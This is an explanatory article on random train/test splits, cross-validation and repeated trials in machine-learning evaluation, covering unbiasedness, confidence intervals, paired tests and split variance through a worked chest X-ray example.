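# Random train/test splits and repeated trials in machine-learning evaluation

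## What are random splits and repeated trials, and what are they for?

A random train/test split divides a dataset by chance into a training set, from which a machine-learning model learns, and a test set, on which researchers check its predictions. A repeated trial is the same experiment run again with new random choices, such as another split or another random start to the training. Researchers split their data because a model's success on examples it has already seen is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones. Any single result also depends partly on luck, so they repeat the experiment to estimate how much. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

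Suppose a hospital archive holds 10,000 chest X-rays, four from each of 2,500 patients, and radiologists have marked 1,000 of the images as showing pneumonia. A developer wants software that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a new X-ray. The developer runs a learning algorithm, which is the whole procedure that turns training data into a predictor, including any tuning along the way. The result is a trained model, a fixed rule that always gives the same answer for the same image. People often call both the algorithm and its result a "model", which causes a lot of confusion. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) formally distinguishes the two: a classifier is a function from inputs to labels, and a learning algorithm is a function from a training sample to a classifier. Most modern learning algorithms also take a seed, a number that fixes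 their random choices. With a different seed or different X-rays, the same algorithm produces a different trained model.

### Training, validation and test data

The developer could write a very short learning algorithm that stores 8,000 training images with their labels, looks up any image it receives, and answers "clear" if it finds no match. This lookup table is right on 100% of the training images, although it has learned nothing about pneumonia. On the other 2,000 images it always answers "clear", so it is right about the 90% that are clear and misses every case of pneumonia.

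Real neural networks can do much the same. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They first replaced the training labels with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. One network, a small version of Inception, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and otherwise the same settings, it again reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test. So a perfect training score doesn't show whether a network will predict well or badly on new images. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the case where a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well, which is usually called benign interpolation.

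Nearly all fitting makes a model score better on its training data than on new data, and memorisation is the extreme case. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, explains that this happens because the noise in the training data influences both the fit and the score computed on those data. Statisticians call the gap between the two scores optimism. For ordinary linear regression with $n$ examples, $k$ coefficients and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, if the linear model is correct, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1-k/n)$ on the training data and $\sigma^2(1+k/n)$ on new outcomes measured at the same inputs. With 100 examples and 20 coefficients, these errors are $0.8\sigma^2$ and $1.2\sigma^2$, so the training error is a third too low. Most learning algorithms have no such formula, but one can still estimate their error on new data by holding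 some data back from training.

Splitting the data into two parts is often not enough, because developers usually try many settings of the algorithm, perhaps fifty, and keep the best. If they choose by test score, they have used the test set to help build the model, and the winning score is partly luck. The usual remedy is to choose with a third part, the validation set. The X-rays might be split into 6,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for a single test at the end. In some papers, "validation" means the final test.

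### Where the method came from

Psychologists used held-out data decades before machine learning existed. In 1931 Selmer Larson randomly divided a sample in an educational study to see how much a regression's correlation shrank on people not used to fit it. de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, trace the next step to a 1950 symposium. There Charles Mosier proposed, in effect, splitting the data in half and testing each half's fit on the other, and Edward Cureton complained that least squares "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data". In engineering, Highleyman (1962) asked how to divide a fixed sample between designing and testing a pattern-recognition machine, and concluded that the test share should never be the smaller one, the reverse of common practice now. In 1968 Frederick Mosteller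 and John Tukey described leaving out one case, fitting the rest, testing on the omitted case, and repeating this for every case. Stone and Seymour Geisser, both statisticians, then turned such checks into a general method, cross-validation, which splits the same dataset several times and averages the scores. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, used the left-out cases to choose among predictors as well as to assess them, and added a second layer of omission to assess the choice. He avoided calling the checking "validation" because the word has "a ring of excessive confidence about it". Geisser independently reached a similar scheme, which allowed for omitting several cases at a time, and published it in 1975 as "predictive sample reuse". Stone illustrated the random split with a cautious statistician who locks part of the sample away from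 himself, while Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, described "a sly client" who withholds data to check on the statistician. Who invented cross-validation depends on what one counts as the invention. Christensen and Johnson (2008), in *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser*, credit Geisser and Stone jointly, and *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) adds a third independent inventor, David Allen. Stone himself credited Mosteller and Tukey with the first clear general statement.

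### How to read a test score

A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is, with 0 for a perfect one. If the model gives a 0.7 chance of pneumonia to an image that shows it, the squared loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A cruder loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Accuracy is the share of right labels, so a model that labels 1,840 of 2,000 test images correctly has an accuracy of 92%, only two percentage points above the lookup table's 90%.

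AUC ("area under the curve") does not have this weakness. It is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, and it can be estimated by counting pairs. Say two images with pneumonia get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clear images get 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The image with pneumonia has the higher score in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The lookup table gives every new image the same score, so all its pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, which makes its AUC 0.5, the same as chance.

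Any of these figures is an estimate about a population, the source from which the examples come. All the chest X-rays that this hospital will take next year form one population, and all those in the country form another. One trained model can have a different accuracy on each. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value that comes from testing on a finite sample. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, tested on 400 X-rays from 400 different patients, it is

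$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400}} = 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a recipe that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The recipe here is roughly the score plus or minus two standard errors, so a measured accuracy of 90% gives an interval from 87% to 93%.

It matters that the 400 patients are different because the formula assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that each example is drawn separately from the same population, like repeated rolls of one die. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The full archive does not meet it if each image counts as an example. Four X-rays of one patient show the same ribs and perhaps the same pacemaker, so each gives information about the others.

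A random split relies on a weaker condition, exchangeability. Examples are exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in any order. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because an ace on top makes an ace underneath less likely, yet an ace is as likely to be fifth as first. For a test score to carry over to future cases, the test examples must be exchangeable with future ones. Lei considers exchangeability a mild assumption, and it is mild compared with specifying a full probability model of the data. It can still fail in ordinary circumstances. If the developer shuffles individual images, a typical test image has other pictures of the same patient in the training set, while an X-ray of a new patient has none.

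### One trained model, or the algorithm behind it

There are two different quantities that someone might want from an evaluation. Write $D$ for the training set, $s$ for the seed, $\hat f_{D,s}$ for the trained model they produce, and $\ell$ for the loss. Then

$$\mathrm{Err}_{D,s} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f_{D,s}(X),\,Y)\;\big|\;D,s\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Err} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Err}_{D,s}\big].$$

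The first expression is the expected error of one trained model. The model is fixed, and only the new case, an X-ray $X$ with its true label $Y$, is random. The second expression averages the first over all possible training sets of that size and all possible seeds. This gives the average error of the learning algorithm.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, define the two quantities this way, except that only the training set varies. They say that a practitioner about to deploy a model cares about the first quantity, while a researcher comparing fitting algorithms may care about the second. For example, a hospital buying X-ray software gets one model with fixed parameters, and knowing how well the vendor's method would have worked if trained on a different archive is of no use to its patients. Someone who publishes a new training method needs the second quantity, because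 readers will run the method on their own data instead of using the author's trained model.

A single trained model's error can differ considerably from the algorithm's average error. For example, a vendor might train an algorithm five times, on five archives of equal size, and get models with true errors of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13%. The algorithm's average error over these runs is 10%, but a hospital that buys the last model gets an error of 13%. A paper that reports only the first model makes the algorithm look better than it is.

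Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, model this with two layers of chance. The true error of each trained model varies around the algorithm's average $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\tau$. The measured error then varies around that model's true error with a standard error $\sigma$, because the test set is finite. A single measured score misses $\mu$ by a typical distance of $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. In the vendor's case, $\tau$ is 2 points and a test on 400 patients has a $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, which gives 2.5 points. If the vendor tests the same trained model on 40,000 patients, $\sigma$ drops to 0.15 points, and the hospital knows the true error of the model it is buying almost exactly. But the uncertainty about the algorithm's average only falls from 2.5 points to 2.0. Testing on more patients can't bring it below that, so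 reducing it further requires training again.

### Examples, runs and datasets

Even an exactly known average error describes an algorithm's performance on only one population. *Evaluation of Learning Algorithms*, a chapter of Northeastern University course notes, distinguishes between a model being better than another on one problem and being better across several. Testing the latter requires a sample of problems. Problems are therefore a third level at which researchers sample, and each level supports a different kind of claim.

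| What varies by chance | What stays fixed | The claim it can support | For the X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | The trained model and the population | This trained model has about this error | "The software we bought is wrong on about 10% of our patients" |
| Runs, each with its own training set or seed | The learning algorithm and the population | This algorithm has about this error on average | "Anyone who trains this way on a similar archive can expect about 10%" |
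| Datasets | The learning algorithm | This algorithm does well on problems of this kind | "The method also beats its rival on CT scans and skin photographs" |

The sampling matches the claim least closely in the lower rows. A test set can be a true random sample of a hospital's patients if someone makes the effort to draw one. New training sets are harder to get because few developers have five archives. They re-split the one they have, and the resulting runs share most of their images. Datasets are usually not chosen at random, because no list of all medical imaging problems exists to draw from. Researchers use collections that are public, well known and easy to download.

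## What does one random split guarantee about a trained model?

A hospital that buys X-ray software wants to know how often one trained model will be wrong about its patients. Suppose the developer keeps one image from each of the 2,500 patients in the archive, picks 1,000 at random for the test, and trains on the other 1,500. The model labels 900 of the test images correctly. Under a few conditions, this 90% is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on new patients, however complicated the model is.

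### Why the test score is unbiased

Write $(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_m,Y_m)$ for the test examples and $L_i=\ell(\hat f_{D,s}(X_i),Y_i)$ for the loss on the $i$-th. The test score is the average loss, $\hat R=\frac1m\sum_i L_i$. The argument takes three steps:

1. Once training is over, the training set $D$ and the seed $s$ no longer change, so the trained model is a fixed function.
2. If the examples are i.i.d. and the test part had no influence on training, a test image is a draw from the same population as the next patient's X-ray, even given $D$ and $s$. So $\mathbb{E}[L_i\mid D,s]=\mathrm{Err}_{D,s}$.
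3. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat R\mid D,s]=\mathrm{Err}_{D,s}$.

An estimate with this property is unbiased, meaning its errors would average to zero over many possible test sets. The argument doesn't depend on the model's form, so it holds even for the lookup table, whose 90% on the test images is also about what it would get on new patients.

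The argument does not hold for the training score. Seldin (2025) explains in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that swapping a test image for a new patient's X-ray leaves the trained model unchanged, but swapping a training image for one may change the model. The swap requires only exchangeability, so the test score stays unbiased even if the test examples are somewhat dependent on each other. However, its margin of error depends on their independence.

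An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. The test score is unbiased for any test size, as Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) note in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, but with a single test image it can only be 0% or 100%.

The guarantee also applies only to the trained model, not the algorithm that produced it. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) gives the example of a paper that states "Logistic regression performs well on this problem" and supports this claim about an algorithm by testing only one fitted model.

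### How far off the score can be

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, each test image is like a flip of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability $e=\mathrm{Err}_{D,s}$. With independent flips, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution with variance $me(1-e)$. Dividing by $m$ gives the share of errors, whose standard error is $\sqrt{e(1-e)/m}$. The developer doesn't know $e$ and uses the measured 10% instead:

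$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{1000}}\approx 0.019.$$

The 95% interval is therefore 90% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which approximates the binomial well when the test set is large.

Hoeffding's inequality needs no such approximation. For independent losses between 0 and 1 and a test set of any size,

$$P\big(|\hat R-\mathrm{Err}_{D,s}|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

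Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}}=\sqrt{\frac{3.69}{2000}}\approx 0.043,$$

or 4.3 points. This margin is more than twice as wide because it has to hold for every error rate, including 50%, where coin flips vary most. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that the inequality is extremely loose when the true rate is near 0 or 1, which is where one hopes a good model's error rate will be. For right-or-wrong losses, one can compute an interval directly from the binomial distribution instead. This exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from 88.0% to 91.8% here. It is almost as narrow as the normal one, and its guarantee holds at every test size. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for other bounded losses, such as the squared error of a predicted probability.

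The same formulas give the number of test examples needed for a margin of plus or minus 1 point at 95% confidence:

| Method | Test examples needed |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, if accuracy is about 90% | 3,458 |
| Normal approximation, worst case (accuracy 50%) | 9,604 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, any accuracy | 18,445 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, rounds the worst case to 10,000 examples and notes that many popular benchmarks have test sets of about that size. It adds that thousands of papers a year nevertheless present improvements of one percentage point or less as important.

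### Small test sets

The normal interval fails when the test set is small. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, so the formula gives an accuracy of exactly 100% with no uncertainty. With 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. The formula estimates the spread from the score itself, so a lucky score near 100% also produces a narrow interval.

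This matters for language models because many of their newer benchmarks contain only tens or hundreds of expensive, expert-written questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the failure by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, where CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated test results for 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the "95%" normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results with replacement, also fell short of 95%.

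They recommend either a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand, or the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy. The standard error now comes from the candidate $p$, so it doesn't vanish when the score is perfect.

| Correct answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
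|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

Experts disagree about the exact binomial interval because they have different goals. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice, while *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) advises always using the exact binomial bound for right-or-wrong losses. The exact interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, but it is wider as a result. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below that for particular accuracies. The exact interval is better for a safety limit, and Wilson is fine for an ordinary report of a score.

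### Comparing two models on the same test set

A second vendor's model scores 91.6% on the same 1,000 X-rays, against 90.0% for the first. The totals hide how often the two models disagree:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 878 | 22 |
| First model wrong | 38 | 62 |

An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from separate groups of patients. The standard error of the gap is then

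$$\sqrt{\frac{0.900\times0.100}{1000}+\frac{0.916\times0.084}{1000}}\approx0.0129,$$

so the gap of 1.6 points is only 1.24 standard errors. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, is 0.22.

But both models saw the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by looking at the difference on each image. On 940 images the difference is zero. If the models are equally good, each of the other 60 is equally likely to favour either one, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60}$. McNemar's test uses

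$$z=\frac{38-22}{\sqrt{38+22}}\approx2.07,$$

which gives a p-value of 0.039. The 95% interval for the gap is about 0.1 to 3.1 points.

The exact sign test replaces the normal approximation with exact coin-flip probabilities. The chance of 22 or fewer heads in 60 fair flips, doubled to cover both directions, is 0.052. So the same 1,000 images give p-values of 0.22, 0.039 and 0.052, and only 0.039 is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

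The unpaired test is wrong here because it ignores the pairing, but choosing between the other two is harder. The exact test's false-alarm rate is usually below 5%, because counts are whole numbers. With 60 disagreements, the result is significant only if one model wins 21 or fewer of them, which happens 2.7% of the time between equal models. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test averaged 2.0%. The ordinary McNemar test averaged 4.3% and sometimes exceeded 5%, by at most 0.4 points. They recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed count from the two-sided exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For the two X-ray models, it gives a p-value of 0.040, which is some evidence for the second model,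 but not much. The evidence would be about as strong at 0.039 or 0.052.

Pairing also saves data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of results from a public language-model leaderboard and found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer examples than an unpaired formula. For the two X-ray models the factor is about 2.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ at the 5% level, a paired test needs about

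$$N=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

examples, where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the per-example differences. With $\delta=0.016$ and $\sigma_D^2=0.06-0.016^2\approx0.0597$, this comes to about 1,830 images. With only 1,000, the chance of detecting a true gap of this size is about 54%. On the leaderboard, 11 of the 40 comparisons had fewer examples than this formula requires.

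### Stratified splits and the size of the test set

A random split can leave too few cases of a rare class in the test set. If a smaller archive has 100 patients, ten of them with pneumonia, a random test set of 20 patients will contain two pneumonia cases on average. But about 9.5% of such test sets contain none, which makes it impossible to test whether the model detects pneumonia. A stratified split avoids this by shuffling each class separately and sending the same fraction of each to the test set. Here it would always put two pneumonia cases in the test set, and every patient would still have a 20% chance of being selected.

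Stratification matters less in larger test sets. Suppose the first X-ray model correctly classifies 60 of the 100 test images with pneumonia and 840 of the 900 clear ones. If the population also has a 10% pneumonia rate, stratification lowers the standard error of the model's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.89 percentage points. It doesn't add pneumonia cases, so the 60% detection rate is still based on only 100 images, and its Wilson interval runs from 50% to 69%.

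A stratified test set has the same class mix as the dataset, which may differ from that of the population. If the archive's collectors had chosen pneumonia cases for half of it, a stratified test set would also be half pneumonia. The same model would then score about 77%, even though it would be correct for about 90% of patients in a hospital where one in ten has the disease.

*PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, says the convention is to use 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but that there is no consensus. *Optimal Data Splitting for Holdout Cross-Validation in Large Covariance Matrix Estimation* (2025) reports that the usual recommendation is to test on 10 to 30%. Percentages are a poor guide because the margin of error depends on the number of test examples. At 90% accuracy, testing on 20% of 1,000 examples gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage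 points, while testing on 20% of a million gives 0.13. Small datasets are common. Eve and colleagues found that, of the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples.

But examples in the test set can't be used for training. Seldin gives the extreme case of training on one example and testing on all the others, which measures the model's performance very precisely but produces a useless model. The best compromise depends on the data and the algorithm. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) examined repeated splits on five datasets and found that the best test share was mostly between 5% and 25%.

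After the test, many developers retrain on all 2,500 patients and deliver the retrained model. It will usually be a bit better than the tested model because it has learned from more data, but the unbiasedness argument applies only to the model trained on 1,500 patients.

### What the random draw secures

Suppose the hospital already uses the software and audits it on 1,000 X-rays picked at random from the 50,000 it took last year. Seldin shows that Hoeffding's inequality also holds for sampling without replacement from a finite list. The measured accuracy is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of the accuracy on all 50,000 with 95% confidence, even if many of the images show the same patients. Because this guarantee comes from the random draw, it requires no assumption about a wider population, but it doesn't cover next year's X-rays.

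A train/test split that is meant to predict performance on future cases has to meet four conditions, and the random draw fully secures only the first:

- *Chance decides which examples go into the test set.* If the archive lists patients by ward, the last 1,000 may differ from the rest. Seldin recommends shuffling for this reason, unless the order carries information worth keeping, such as time.
- *The examples are independent units.* Shuffling can't make them so. If the 1,000 test images came from 250 patients and the model always got all four images of a patient right or all four wrong, the margin would be 3.7 points instead of 1.9. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 brain-wave recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. If some of a patient's images are also in the training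 set, the score can be biased as well.
- *The test set stays untouched until the end.* The draw separates the data once, and after that it is up to the developer. Seldin's example is someone who tests one method, dislikes the result, and switches to a neural network because it scores better on the same test set. The network's test score is then no longer unbiased.
- *Future cases resemble the dataset.* A random split makes the test examples resemble the training examples, but both come from the past. Using the model can itself change the future. Seldin mentions software that predicts congestion on a computer network: if operators reroute traffic because of its predictions, the predictions stop being true.

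## What is gained by splitting the same data again and again?

Averaging over several splits makes a score depend less on which examples are in the test set, and it needs no new data. But it takes more computing time, and the average does not describe any single trained model.

Suppose a smaller archive holds 1,000 X-rays, each from a different patient. An 80/20 split tests on only 200 of them, so at an accuracy of 90% the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. Splitting again gives the other 800 images a turn in the test set. There are three common ways to do it:

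- *K-fold cross-validation.* The developer shuffles the images and deals them into $K$ equal parts, or folds. With $K=5$, each fold has 200 images. The developer trains on four folds, tests on the fifth, and continues until every fold has been the test set once. The result is the average of the five scores. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with one image per fold and 1,000 training runs.
- *Repeated K-fold.* The developer reshuffles and does the whole procedure again. Ten repetitions of five-fold take 50 training runs and test every image ten times.
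- *Repeated random splitting*, also known as Monte Carlo cross-validation. Each split draws a new random test set of 200 images, regardless of the earlier draws. The developer can stop after any number of splits, but some images get tested more than others. After five splits, an image still has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of never having been in a test set.

Anything that learns from the data, including tuning and early stopping, has to happen again inside each training part.

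### Which error cross-validation estimates

After five-fold cross-validation, the developer usually throws the five models away and trains a final one on all 1,000 images. The cross-validation score estimates the algorithm's average error when trained on 800 images. That estimate is slightly pessimistic for the final model, because more data usually helps.

One might still hope that the score reflects the luck of this particular archive. If the data happened to produce a bad model, cross-validation on the same data should notice. Bates and colleagues prove that for ordinary linear regression it doesn't. They assume that the linear model is correct, that the noise is normal with constant variance, and that the loss is squared error. The proof has three steps:

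1. For given inputs, the true error of the fitted model depends on the data only through its fitted coefficients. The further they are from the true ones, the worse the predictions.
2. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the full model's fitted values. To see why, add three times the patient's age to every outcome. The regression in each fold then adds exactly 3 to its age coefficient, its predictions move by the same amount as the outcomes, and every held-out error stays the same. The same goes for any other linear change, so the coefficients drop out.
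3. In this model, the residuals and the fitted coefficients are statistically independent once the inputs are given.

So the score doesn't show whether the noise led to good or bad coefficients. Bates and colleagues point out that if someone collected new outcomes for the same inputs and cross-validated this second dataset, the result would estimate the first model's error just as well. The score is therefore closer, on average, to the error of a typical model than to the error of the model being evaluated.

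With few coefficients and a lot of data, all the models the algorithm might produce have nearly the same error, so it hardly matters whether the score estimates the final model's error or the average error of those models. If the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of examples, the correlation between the score and the final model's error goes to zero. The proof covers only linear regression without a penalty on large coefficients. In simulations with logistic regression, the correlation was small but somewhat higher, and with a penalty, the score weakly tracked the final model's error.

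The result also applies to a developer who tests on a single split and then retrains on all the data, but not to one who delivers the tested model itself.

### How fast the variance falls

Let $v$ be the variance of the score from one split and $c$ the covariance between the scores from two different splits. The variance of the average of $K$ scores adds up $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances and divides by $K^2$:

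$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{v}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,c.$$

More splits shrink the first term towards zero, but the second approaches the covariance $c$. The covariance arises because all the splits reuse the same 1,000 images.

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), whose result Eve and colleagues use, suggested the approximation $c\approx t\,v$, where $t$ is the test share. Two random test sets that each take 20% of the images have, on average, 20% of their images in common. If the losses didn't depend on which images the model was trained on, this overlap would be the only source of correlation. The variance relative to a single split is then $t+(1-t)/K$:

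| Random splits | Relative variance | Standard error for the X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 0.24 | 1.0 points |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.95 points |

The floor of 0.95 points is the standard error of a single test on all 1,000 images. By this calculation, the first five splits provide most of the benefit, and going from five to 20 quadruples the computing time while lowering the standard error by about a quarter of a point.

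### Sample gain

Eve and colleagues measured whether the benefit runs out that early. Their sample gain is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of $K$ splits. A gain of 5 means that repeated splits with 200 test images give the same precision as a single test on 1,000.

To measure it, they needed to know the true error of every trained model, so they used very large datasets. They drew a small study set from each and split it repeatedly, holding out 20% for testing. They then measured each model's error nearly exactly on a separate set of 100,000 or more examples. They subtracted this error from the model's test score, which left only the noise from the finite test set. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times on simulated data and 50 times on real data.

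The simulated task was a regression with 1,000 training examples. The table's second column shows what Nadeau and Bengio's approximation predicts. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The last algorithm applies ridge regression to 50 random transformations of the inputs and draws new transformations in every training run.

| Splits | Approximation | Ridge regression | Small neural network | Random features |
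|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 14.8 |

Ridge regression follows the approximation closely, while the other two far exceed its maximum of 5. On real data, 20 splits gave gains of 7.6 to 11.1 for four image networks trained on 400 images of lymph-node tissue, and 6.1 to 11.1 for three language models trained on 1,000 Yelp reviews. These figures are rough, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.7 for both values of 11.1.

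The approximation fails for unstable algorithms because it treats a second test of the same image as worthless. Ridge regression produces nearly the same model from every split, so an image that one model gets wrong the next will get wrong too. Neural networks that trained on different splits make partly different mistakes, so testing an image again with a new model adds information. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' losses on the same held-out examples, the gain is roughly

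$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,t\rho}.$$

With $t=0.2$ and $\rho=1$, this can never exceed 5. With $\rho=0.3$, it is 9.3 after 20 splits and has a ceiling of about 17.

A developer can estimate the product $t\rho$, which Eve and colleagues call the redundancy, after three splits and without any extra data. They recommend stopping early if it is high. Of 12,150 simulated runs, none in the top third for redundancy belonged to a configuration with a gain of 8 or more after 20 splits. A low redundancy is a reason to continue, but it doesn't guarantee a large gain. The method needs a loss for each example, so it doesn't work for AUC.

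A gain of 10 reflects only the reduction in noise from the test examples. The true errors of the trained models also vary, and because all the models learn from the same archive, anything unusual about it affects every split. Eve and colleagues found that the covariance between splits was typically ten to a thousand times larger before they subtracted the true errors than after. More splits can't reduce this shared variation, so the uncertainty about the algorithm's average error falls by much less than the sample gain suggests.

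### Retraining on one fixed split

Many deep-learning researchers keep one fixed split, train on it several times with different seeds, and average the scores. This takes as much computation as using new splits but removes less noise. If the 200 test images happen to be easy, they are easy for every retrained model, so the average stays too high no matter how many seeds are used.

Eve and colleagues divide the test noise into a part that all models trained on a split have in common and a part that changes with the seed. Averaging $K$ retrained models divides the second part by $K$ and leaves the first untouched. They compared the two uses of 20 training runs on simulated data with 100 training examples:

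| Algorithm | Noise that changes with the seed | Gain, one fixed split | Gain, 20 new splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0% | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 200 randomised decision trees | 1% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Small neural network | 55% | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Random features | 65% | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Training ridge regression involves no randomness, so retraining it 20 times on one split gives the same model every time. Even for the two algorithms whose results varied most with the random seed, new splits were three to four times as useful as retraining on the same split.

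### When the usual winner has the lower average

More splits can also change which of two algorithms comes out ahead, sometimes only because there is less noise. With 240 tissue images for training, the network MobileNetV2 had a true average accuracy 0.9 points higher than DenseNet121's. A single split ranked the two correctly in 46% of runs, no better than a coin flip, while 20 splits did so in 82%.

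When two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, were trained on 3,000 Yelp reviews, BERT's average accuracy was about 0.6 points higher. But with a single split, XLM-RoBERTa came first in 76% of runs, and testing on more reviews didn't help. XLM-RoBERTa usually won, but its training occasionally failed and it scored very badly, which pulled its average below BERT's. Twenty splits will probably include some of these failures, which a single split will probably miss. With 20 splits, BERT came first in 56% of runs, up from 24% with one split, but that is still far from a reliable ranking.

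BERT isn't obviously the better choice here. Someone who trains once without checking the result should care about the average, but a developer who would notice a failed run and train again might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

### K-fold or random splits?

A theoretical result seems to contradict the advice to keep splitting. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, divide the variance of a cross-validation score into two parts. Sampling variance comes from having this archive instead of another one, and split noise comes from the random assignment to training and test sets. Repeating K-fold $R$ times, with a new shuffle each time, gives

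$$\mathrm{Var}=\text{sampling variance}+\frac{\text{split noise of one K-fold run}}{R}.$$

K-fold provably has no split noise at first order, that is, in the part of the variance that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. However the data are shuffled, each example is tested once and helps train $K-1$ models. To this order, no other scheme that trains on the same number of examples can have a lower variance, and repeating K-fold does not reduce the variance further. Repeated random splitting is worse because chance decides how often each example is tested. Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, five random splits reach a relative variance of 0.36, while five-fold cross-validation reaches the floor of 0.2 with the same number of training runs.

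The two papers are compatible because part of the gain that Eve and colleagues measured between five and 20 random splits only makes up for this uneven testing. On the tissue images, DenseNet121 gained 6.3 after one pass of five-fold cross-validation, compared with 3.5 after five random splits. Three more passes raised the gain only to 6.6.

But the three extra passes did help two other networks, raising the gain from 3.9 to 7.1 for MobileNetV2 and from 5.0 to 8.5 for WideResNet101. The intervals are wide, but a first-order theorem does not rule out such improvements, because it assumes that the joint effects of several examples on the score are small compared with their separate effects. That assumption is plausible for a stable algorithm with plenty of data and doubtful for a large network with 240 images. O'Connell and Speiser themselves note that if the joint effects are large, a single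 K-fold run also has large split noise, which repetition reduces.

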